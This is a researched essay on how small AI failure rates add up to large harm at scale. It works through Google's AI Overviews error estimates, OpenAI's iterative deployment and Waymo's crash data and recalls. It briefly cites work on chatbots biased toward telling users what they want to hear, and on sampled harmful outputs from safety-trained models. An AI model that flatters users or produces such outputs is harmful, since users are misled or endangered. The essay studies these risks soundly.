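# Total Harm from Small AI Failure Rates at Mass Scale

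## How failure rate, reach and severity combine

People send billions of queries a day to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and other AI systems choose much of what people see on their screens. All of these systems sometimes fail, and companies release them early, while their limits are still obvious. If an early AI system is weak, is the harm it can do also small?

"Weak" here refers to a system's capability, meaning how difficult a task it can do, regardless of how many people use it. Reach is how many people use the system or are exposed to it, and how often. Severity is how much damage one failure does to those it affects. The failure rate is the share of uses in which the system does something it should not.

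### The formula

Aggregate harm, the total damage over all uses in some period, is a product:

H = N × p × s

If N is the number of uses, p the failure rate per use, and s the average severity of a failure, the expected total harm is N × p × s. This is a simple case of what risk analysts call expected risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) expresses expected risk as the probability of each possible event times its severity, summed over all events. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk over time, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period and includes the number of people affected.

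Suppose a simple chatbot handles 5 billion messages a week, fails in one message in 100,000, and does one unit of damage per failure. It does 50,000 units of damage a week. A far more capable system with a million uses a week, the same failure rate, and failures a hundred times as severe does 1,000 units, a fiftieth as much. But if its failures were 100,000 times as severe as the chatbot's, it would do a million units, twenty times as much as the chatbot. Whether reach or capability matters more therefore depends on how widely each system is used and how often and how severely it fails.

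The formula has no separate term for capability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes, which lowers p, but people may also trust it with higher-stakes tasks, which raises s, and more people may want to use it, which raises N.

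Some failures cause no harm, such as when a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine but the pharmacist notices. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) therefore separates the probability of a failure from the probability that the failure turns into harm. That second probability depends on how much the system does without a human check. In the shorter formula, s must be the average severity of all failures, including the harmless ones.

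Severity also has to be averaged over failures, not over users. Suppose 99% of users meet a failure once in 10,000 uses, and the remaining 1%, perhaps people in a mental health crisis, meet one in every 100. Half of all failures then fall on that 1%, though the overall rate of about one in 5,000 looks fine. If each failure also hurts them ten times as much as it hurts other users, multiplying the overall failure rate by the severity for a typical user gives about a fifth of the true total. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when to deploy language models, similarly warns that a system can meet every limit on average while one group has a much higher failure rate. It adds that an operator that counts only its own refunds and fines leaves out the damage to users.

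### Subtracting the baseline

H is a gross figure. The harm a system adds to the world is H minus the baseline, which is the harm that would have occurred without the system, or with what people would have used instead. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defends the principle behind this subtraction, that an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. He imagines a hundred trapped miners whom four rescuers can save by standing on a platform. A fifth rescuer who joins them can claim an equal share of the credit, twenty lives, but adds nothing because the other four would have saved everyone.

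The same reasoning applies to harm. Say that a chatbot answers 10 million health questions a week and 2% of its answers mislead, which makes 200,000 misleading answers. If the users would otherwise have gone to a search engine and been wrong 3% of the time, the chatbot has prevented 100,000 errors. If half of them would instead have asked a nurse who is wrong 0.5% of the time, the baseline drops to 175,000 and the chatbot has added 25,000. The gross count is the same in both cases and the net effect has the opposite sign. Nobody observes the baseline directly, so much of the dispute over harm at scale is really a dispute over what people would have done otherwise. (Even the net figure leaves out benefits other than avoided harm.)

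### Per message, per conversation, per user

A failure rate means little without its unit. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might have 100 million users who each have seven ten-message conversations a week, and one message in 10,000 gets a harmful reply.

| Unit | Failure rate | Count in one week |
|---|---|---|
| Per message | 0.01% | 700,000 of 7 billion messages |
| Per conversation | about 0.1% | about 700,000 of 700 million conversations |
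| Per user per week | about 0.7% | about 700,000 of 100 million users |

Over a year, about 30% of users meet the fault at least once. A company that reports a failure rate of 0.01% of messages and a critic who reports 30% of users can both be right about the same fault. But multiplying a rate in one unit by a count in another gives the wrong total. For example, applying the weekly rate of 0.7% of users to the 7 billion messages gives 49 million failures, which is 70 times the correct number.

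Converting between units also requires knowing how failures cluster. The table assumes that they occur at random. If the same 700,000 harmful replies all went to 10,000 users who received nothing else, the rate per message would be unchanged, but the weekly rate per user would be 0.01% instead of 0.7%, and those users would receive an average of 70 harmful replies each.

The same spread appeared in a real fault that began in August 2025, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its peak, while about 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, encountered it at least once. Even a steady rate of 0.8% could affect that many users, because someone who sends 45 requests has a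 30% chance of encountering the fault if failures occur at random.

The choice of unit also has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Gasiola and colleagues point out that the probability depends on which event one picks. The chance that a given interaction causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over people and time. Since the Act leaves part of the risk assessment to companies, they can pick the interpretation that suits them. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and propose requiring estimates under several interpretations.

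### The chance of at least one failure

Warnings about scale often take the form that a rare failure is bound to happen somewhere. If each use goes right with probability 1 − p, and uses are independent of one another, then all N of them go right with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p, the chance of at least one failure is very nearly 1 − e^(−Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. The chance is about 10% when Np is 0.1, 63% when it is 1, 95% when it is 3, and over 99% when it is 5.

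If each of N queries has a chance p of producing a harmful output, the expected number of harmful outputs is Np. This is close to the chance of at least one harmful output only when Np is well below 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sets the two roughly equal for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number is then 1 a day, but the chance of at least one is 63%.

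In their experiments, they gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful output for 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 varied answers to each request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

At least one failure becomes nearly certain once the expected count reaches about five, but five bad answers among a million may not matter much. How much the first failure matters depends on its severity. Parfit asks what would happen if nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million risk, when each component of a reactor had that chance, on any day, of failing in a way that caused a catastrophe. With 100 reactors of 1,000 such components each (numbers added here for illustration), the chance of a catastrophe would be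 63% after ten days and 95% after a month. The at-least-one formula is appropriate in this case because a single failure is catastrophic. For a chatbot that occasionally gives bad advice about a phone contract, H matters instead.

### Two things that "small" can mean

The expected harm to each user can be small because the harm is minor or because it is unlikely. Suppose a system wastes one minute of each of its 100 million users' time. The failure rate p is 1, the severity s is tiny, and the total loss is about 190 years. Now suppose another system gives each of its 100 million users a one-in-20-million chance of dying 38 years early. Here p is tiny and s is large, but five people die on average, so the formula gives the same total loss of about 190 years.

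Parfit thought it a mistake to ignore very small chances or very small effects when large numbers of people are involved, because the large number roughly cancels out the small one. His example of a small chance is a vote with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding an American presidential election. With 200 million Americans, as there were when he wrote, the expected benefit of that vote is twice the average benefit per person of having the better president. He thought it reasonable, though mistaken, to say that a benefit too small to notice is no benefit, but unreasonable to say that a very small chance is no chance.

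Writing on AI uses both meanings, often without saying which. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values developers should build into AI, deals with trivial harms. It argues that a 1% bias per interaction towards telling users what they want to hear becomes a measurable loss of accurate information across a population. Angell and colleagues are concerned with rare outputs that could be grave. The two kinds of harm need different evidence. A slight effect on everyone appears, if at all, as a shift in an average, which a study needs a great many people to detect. A grave effect on five people in 100 million will not noticeably move any average, so researchers learn of it from individual cases.

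### Independent and common-cause failures

The calculations so far have mostly treated failures as independent, meaning that one user's bad answer doesn't change the chance that the next user gets one. But software often has common-cause failures, in which one fault affects many users at once because they all use the same model.

A system with a billion uses a day and an average failure rate of one in a million per use averages 1,000 failures a day. If the failures are independent, almost every day has between 900 and 1,100 of them. A system could have the same average if it worked perfectly on 999 days in 1,000 and a bad update made it fail in one use in 1,000 on the remaining day. It would then have a million failures on one day in roughly three years. The at-least-one formula doesn't apply to this second system, because the chance of any failure on a given day is one in 1,000 instead of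 nearly certain. Someone who watched it for a year would have about a 70% chance of seeing no failures.

Insurers care about this difference because they have to pay all the claims from a shared fault at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once. Hospitals and crisis lines also have limited capacity, so a burst of failures can make each one more severe. But a developer can remove a shared fault for everyone at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update.

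Using several models helps less when they make the same errors. If five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, all five will wrongly reject one applicant in 100,000. If they all rely on the same model, all five will wrongly reject one in ten. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes judging such systems by their joint failure probability rather than by each model's own error rate. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that errors are independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

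Correlated failures are older than language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write the same program independently. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also cites a finding that, across many pairs of models, errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. So although more capable models may fail less often, using one to check another becomes less effective.

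### Why iterative deployment depends on limited early harm

Iterative deployment means releasing increasingly capable AI systems in steps, so that developers find and fix faults while the stakes are limited. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, argues for releasing less powerful versions first, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right", and for letting society adapt while the stakes are "relatively low". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, adds that learning from the current system is how to make the next one safe, and that the possible consequences grow as AI becomes more powerful. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still counts the strategy among the most important things the company has figured out.

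According to the argument, each release does some harm until the developer finds and fixes its faults, and this harm is justified if it is small compared with the later harm that the lessons prevent. A weak system keeps the stakes low if "stakes" means the worst that a single failure can do. If it means aggregate harm, the stakes also depend on the number of users, which can be enormous even when a system is at an early stage in capability. OpenAI also said in its 2023 statement that it wants to promote wider use.

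A developer could limit the harm by starting with few users, but it would learn less about rare faults. In a trial where 10,000 people each send 70 messages in a week, a fault that affects one message in a million has only an even chance of appearing at all. With 100 million people sending messages at the same rate, that fault would occur about 7,000 times a week.

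## The view that reach sets the scale of early harm

One view is that the number of users determines how much early harm an AI system does. On this view, a mediocre system with billions of users will do more harm than a capable system with few, because it has many more chances to fail. The reasoning comes from public health, where it predates chatbots by decades.

### Rose's prevention paradox

Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of falling ill, and a million others each have a 0.1% chance. A person in the small group is a hundred times as likely to fall ill, but the small group has 100 cases and the large one has 1,000. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this pattern in 1981 and 1985. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The risk for a mother in her early forties was almost 19 times that for a mother under 30, but women under 30 had 78% of all babies, and so had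 about half of the babies with Down's syndrome. Women of 40 and over had 13% of the babies with the syndrome.

Rose concluded that doctors who treat only high-risk people will often miss most of the disease. Lowering everyone's risk a little can prevent more cases while doing almost nothing for any one person, which he called the prevention paradox. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, where most dementia cases over 29 years of follow-up arose among people at normal risk.

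The idea is easy to state but hard to apply consistently. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John recalls an epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving slightly too fast when the police could have gone after reckless young drivers. John thinks this reflects more than bad arithmetic, because we have moral reasons to care about the people at greatest risk as well as about total harm.

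*Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that targeting the high-risk group can still work better when that group produces many of the cases. In the example above, the large group produces more cases because it has 1,000 times as many people and its risk is only 100 times lower. If its risk were 0.005%, it would produce 50 cases, half as many as the small group.

Rose was counting cases of a single disease, so he could weight every case equally. AI failures differ in severity, so a more widely used system causes more total harm only if its larger audience outweighs any lower harm per use.

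Two of Rose's other remarks apply fairly well to a mass-market product. He described a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol drug given to people who mostly would have stayed healthy without it. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though there was only about one fatal complication per 1,000 people a year. Rose warned that risks this low may be impossible to detect. He also pointed out that a cause is hardest to identify when everyone is exposed to it. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing individuals would conclude that lung cancer was genetic.

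### A system that users did not choose

The best-known attempt to count the failures of a mass-market AI system concerns Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that have appeared at the top of many search pages since 2024. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) suggest that AI Overviews are the most consequential generative AI product because they reach the most people, even if some others are more capable. Google reports more than two billion users.

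People choose to open a chatbot, but anyone who searches Google gets an overview by default and may not realise that AI wrote it. The overviews therefore reached Google's existing search audience regardless of their quality. Google also doesn't have to use its best model for them. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that Search was probably running a smaller, less capable version of Gemini, Google's family of models, when outsiders tested it.

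Readers seldom follow the links in an AI overview, so few will discover an error that way. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The study was observational, and some people who didn't click may not have cared much about the answer.

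### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure how often the overviews are wrong. Oumi typed each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, into Google in October 2025, when the overviews ran on Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The overviews it could assess were correct 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second. In its report, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Times combined the 91% figure with Google's five trillion searches a year and estimated "tens of millions" of wrong answers every hour.

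Google (2025) put the number of searches at more than five trillion a year, or about 571 million an hour. Nine percent of that is 51 million an hour, or roughly 860,000 a minute. The multiplication is correct, but it applies a failure rate from one set of searches to a different and much larger set.

The calculation assumes that every search shows an AI overview. Chapekis and colleagues found overviews on 18% of searches in March 2025. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found overviews on 13.7%, though half of the queries were about sport, where overviews are uncommon. Among queries phrased as questions, the share was 64.7%. More recent commercial estimates are much higher. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives figures of 43% from the web analytics firm Similarweb and 48% from its competitor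 Semrush.

If 43% to 48% of searches show an AI overview, the total falls to between 22 and 25 million wrong summaries an hour, which still just about fits "tens of millions". At 18%, it is 9 million. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a maximum of 225 billion wrong summaries a year, the result if half of all searches show an overview.

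Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google." He has a point. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that human trainers wrote the questions for OpenAI's SimpleQA, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, and kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. GPT-4o answered 38% of the final questions correctly without web access. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, called Google's objection "somewhat valid" in an interview with Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*.

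The filter probably makes the error rate higher than it would be for everyday searches. Oumi also repeated a search several times if no overview appeared, so its sample may include answers that Google shows only some of the time. But every SimpleQA question has one short answer that never changes. Many real questions, such as whether a rash needs a doctor, have no such answer, and overviews could do worse on them. Google could presumably measure this, but it has not published an independently verified accuracy figure, as the data scientist David Bader complained to Ortiz.

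Google also objected that SimpleQA is full of mistakes and that Oumi used one AI to grade another. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare each overview with the official answer, and used its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited sources supported the text. Oumi says people checked a small sample of both models' results.

Google researchers had already reviewed the benchmark in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They found wrong answers in the key and many repetitive questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Resolving conflicts between sources and allowing a range for numerical answers raised one Gemini model's score from 54.0% to 58.4%. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three points. That reply is weaker than it looks because the researchers later removed questions that all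 the leading models got right, which lowered the score to 55.6%.

OpenAI's own quality check gives some idea of how much marking can affect a measured error rate. Wei and colleagues had another human trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and an AI grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. They checked all 56 by hand and found that 15 were right, 28 had exposed a fault in the question, and 13 were real mistakes. The trainer's measured error rate was therefore 5.6%, but the true rate was 1.3%. If Oumi's test produced spurious errors at the same rate, the true error rate for the overviews would be about 4.7% instead of 9%. This is a rough correction, since Oumi used a different grader.

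The table shows what both adjustments do to the hourly total.

| Share of searches with an overview | If 9% are wrong | If 4.7% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 27 million |
| 48% (Semrush, July 2026) | 25 million | 13 million |
| 43% (Similarweb, July 2026) | 22 million | 12 million |
| 18% (Chapekis and colleagues, March 2025) | 9 million | 5 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues, spring 2026) | 7 million | 4 million |

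Xu and colleagues ran a check that doesn't depend on SimpleQA. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and had a model compare each claim with the pages that the overview cited. The cited pages didn't support 11% of the claims, and contradicted 2.7%. Some of the 11% comes from the method, because the researchers couldn't read social media posts and because weather pages had changed before the researchers collected them. On the most generous assumption about the social media posts, the figure falls to 5.3%.

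Those rates are per claim, and an overview contains about 13 claims. Only 42% of the overviews had full support for every claim. A claim can also match its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcaster, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship he had invented, and a day later Google was listing him as the top competitor among technology journalists.

Google's objections therefore lower the estimate considerably, but they still leave millions of wrong answers an hour. The trend also supports the reach view. In mid-2025, Similarweb found overviews on roughly 15% of searches, and that October Oumi found 15% of overviews wrong, so about 2.3% of all searches would have produced a wrong overview. At the later rates of 43% and 9%, the share is 3.9%. The dates don't line up exactly and the error rates come from SimpleQA, but on these figures wrong answers per search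 rose by about 70% even as the system became considerably more accurate.

### From a wrong answer to a harm

A wrong answer does damage only if somebody believes it and does something worse as a result. One of the errors Oumi found gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The Miami Herald article opens with Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He read in the overview that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, but a newspaper headline about the death appeared just below. He was briefly confused but no worse off.

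Nobody has measured how often such errors lead to harm, and the total depends on that rate more than on anything in the table. At 22 million wrong answers an hour, there would be about 190,000 serious injuries or losses a year if one error in a million led to one, and about 190 if one in a billion did. This uncertainty spans a factor of a thousand, while the dispute over benchmarks and graders concerns a factor of two or so.

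Serious harm is most likely on health questions, and the evidence about them is mixed. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit in which overviews appeared on 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. But in the data from Xu and colleagues, 94.8% of claims about health were supported, the highest share of any topic, although the sample included only 74 health overviews. If errors are rarest on health questions, multiplying the average error rate across all topics by the severity of a bad medical answer will overestimate the total harm.

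### What people would have read instead

The estimate also has no baseline. The Decoder points out that ordinary websites contain errors too, and that the study doesn't show whether users are better informed with overviews or without them.

By the benchmark's own marking, the human trainer who answered SimpleQA questions got 5.6% wrong and the overviews got 9% wrong. If everyone would otherwise have done as well as the trainer, and 43% of searches show an overview, the overviews add about 8 million errors an hour rather than 22 million. But this comparison is unfair to Google, because OpenAI kept only questions on which two trainers had agreed and at least one model had failed, which favours people over machines. A paid trainer is probably also more careful than someone searching on a phone. If ordinary searchers would have got 12% wrong, the overviews prevent about 7 million errors an hour.

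Evidence about sources doesn't settle the matter either. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page results. But they scored slightly lower than the top result alone, which is as far as many people read. No one has measured how accurate readers' final beliefs are with and without an overview.

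### Who holds the view

Bader states this view outright. He told Ortiz that the number to worry about "is not the accuracy rate, it is the scale", and spoke of misinformation on an industrial scale. Others supply parts of the argument. Rose, who wasn't writing about software, provided the arithmetic, and Oumi provided an error rate. *Why Google Search AI Overviews Are a “Misinformation Machine”*, a blog post from April 2026, stresses that small percentages become vast numbers of people at Google's size. Xu and colleagues come closest to weighing reach against capability, but they make the weaker claim that the overviews are consequential, not that they are the most harmful, and they did not measure effects on users.

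Even Bader compares scale with accuracy only within one product, but the full thesis needs a comparison with a more capable system that fewer people use. Suppose such a system handles a million requests an hour and also fails 9% of the time. It makes 90,000 errors an hour, so each would have to do about 245 times as much damage as a wrong overview for the two systems to do equal harm. A difference that large is unlikely if both systems answer trivia questions, but easy to reach if the capable system sets drug doses and the typical wrong overview misdates a museum.

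## The view that early failures stay bounded and correctable

People who favour releasing AI systems early accept that a widely used system makes many mistakes. They argue that a weak system can do only limited damage with each mistake, and may do less than whatever people would otherwise have used. They also argue that wide use reveals its faults quickly, and the developer can then correct the one model that everyone shares.

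### OpenAI's case for learning by release

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. If AGI arrives that way, experience with today's systems teaches little about the dangerous system that follows, and developers can only practise by treating weak systems with more caution than those systems seem to need. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld the language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so each release provides evidence about the next.

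The company cautions, however, that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says some future models may be too risky for general release, and it might limit those to trusted users or secure settings.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the company has put the burden of proof in the wrong place. He complained that OpenAI's position favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That standard would be especially hard to meet for a mass-market product. As Rose's clofibrate example showed, a risk can be too low to detect easily and still kill many people.

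OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had learned, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence for releasing systems in steps, but weaker evidence for releasing them early to the public, because OpenAI found these failures without a mass audience.

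### Capability as a limit on severity

A chatbot that cannot design a virus will not design one even over a billion conversations. In the formula, low capability caps s, the severity of a failure.

A ceiling on s rules out a single catastrophe but does not limit H, so the total harm can still be large, as with the system that wasted a minute of everyone's time.

The claim that a system "cannot" do a dangerous task also has to mean that it never succeeds. If a system succeeds once in a million attempts, a few hundred tests will probably show no successes, but a billion attempts will produce about 1,000. Angell and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sampled 10,000 answers to each harmful request.

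A system too limited to do much harm by succeeding at a dangerous task can still do serious harm by failing at an important one. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. The tool was far less capable than a modern chatbot, but patients can die when a case of sepsis is missed.

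Narayanan and Kapoor make a better version of the argument, one that doesn't depend on AI staying weak. They separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect capability to keep growing, but think people can control how much power they give AI systems. Before an organisation lets a system make consequential decisions, it will want to see the system work reliably on less critical tasks. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

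They have some evidence for this. They compiled a list of about 50 ways institutions use predictions about individuals to make decisions, such as assessing the risk of child maltreatment. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Safety was a major reason, since complex models are harder to test for every situation that might arise.

This kind of gatekeeping works best when an institution decides what the system may do. No hospital decides whether a person at home asks a chatbot about chest pain. Individual users can turn to a general-purpose chatbot for serious tasks before it has been shown to work on easier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations its developers had not anticipated, and say that it was fortunately not a highly consequential application. But how consequential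 a chatbot is can depend on what each user uses it for.

They also concede that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. Such an agent would not need to be especially clever. Losing the data on one laptop is a modest harm, but losing it on all of them at once would be catastrophic, so the agent's reach would play the role that capability plays in the argument.

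*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. If that is right, AI's good record with limited powers is weak evidence about what happens once people grant it much greater powers.

### Waymo and the harm of the alternative

Even a system that does serious damage can be worth releasing if the alternative does more. RAND (2026), a research organisation, argues that the value of AI depends on the benefit left after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. The best evidence that an AI system can pass this test comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

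By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compared their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

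The gross harm is therefore about 180 injury crashes, compared with a baseline of about 1,020, so the net effect is 841 fewer crashes. The Waymo figure includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

Waymo made this comparison itself, which is a reason for caution, but its researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The company must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, Waymo used police crash records and official mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This matters because crash rates vary by location, with the human rate in San Francisco more than three times the rate in Phoenix.

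Waymo also raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. This is the most debatable step, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it compares Waymo with current traffic, not with a careful driver in a new car. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model cars driven by people. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too little to draw conclusions.

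Some Waymo passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. Even if those alternatives caused no injuries, Waymo would reduce injuries overall as long as more than about 18% of its miles replaced human driving.

Waymo uses the same reasoning against waiting for perfect cars. Delay also harms people, though nobody can identify which ones. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the choice between releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones, and found that earlier release could prevent more harm.

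### How quickly wide use exposes a fault

If a developer notices a fault after k reports, and a fraction r of failures lead to a report, then on average k/r failures happen before the developer notices. This average doesn't depend on the number of users, because a larger audience speeds up failures and reports by the same factor.

Reach matters again while the developer is correcting the fault. The table assumes that the fault occurs in one use in a million, 1% of failures are reported, the developer notices after 50 reports, and the repair takes 14 days.

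| Uses per day | Days before the developer notices | Failures before then | Failures during the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1,000 | 5,000 | 70 |
| 5 billion | 1 | 5,000 | 70,000 |

The larger system has 1,000 times as many uses but only about 15 times as many failures in total. This supports early release, and shows that multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses over several years can exaggerate the harm from a fault that someone will correct. But 93% of the larger system's failures happen after the developer knows about the fault. If the developer could withdraw the faulty version within a day, the total would fall from 75,000 to 10,000.

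The result also depends heavily on r. If only one failure in 10,000 leads to a report, 500,000 failures will occur before the developer notices. People report a chatbot that insults them, but they can't report a false answer they believe, and they may enjoy an answer that flatters them. Monitoring can find some of what users miss. Waymo, for example, can review what its cars do on the road. That is how it discovered in September 2025 that one of them had slowed for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.

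### One correction, and one fault, for every user

A company that runs one model for everybody can correct a fault for all its users at once, whereas no one can correct a bad habit in every human driver at once. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, and has also reported fewer poor responses in sensitive conversations after a later change. Waymo can do much the same with its cars. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded section of road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that all 3,791 driverless cars had the defect, and that on the same day Waymo restricted where and when all of them could drive. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

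Freeway construction zones proved much harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates:

- On April 11, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did so on April 19.
- Waymo began reviewing these events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until it had introduced some mitigations.
- On May 18, seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
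- Between June 16 and June 29, it updated the software in every driverless car. It began returning to freeways on June 25.

The recall covered 3,871 cars, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. On November 5, a little over four months after the return to freeways, three more cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles described a pattern of "recurrent incursions" that earlier corrections had not fixed. The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11.

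Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. The company also issued two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning police officers directing traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

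The school bus fault followed a similar course. Waymo replaced the affected software in November 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now asking whether the update failed, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

So a correction can reach every car and still not work, and an update can also introduce a fault to every car. The school bus recall covered software starting with the release of August 20, 2025, which suggests that an earlier update introduced the problem.

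These faults did little damage, however. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, though the recall over hand signals followed a collision. Waymo can also withdraw the whole fleet, which limits the harm a bad update could do. If the cars drive 5 million miles a week (Waymo says only that they drive "millions"), a faulty update would have to cause injury crashes at about 45 times the human rate for a full week to cancel out the 841 crashes avoided so far. Waymo, the police or the passengers would surely notice sooner.

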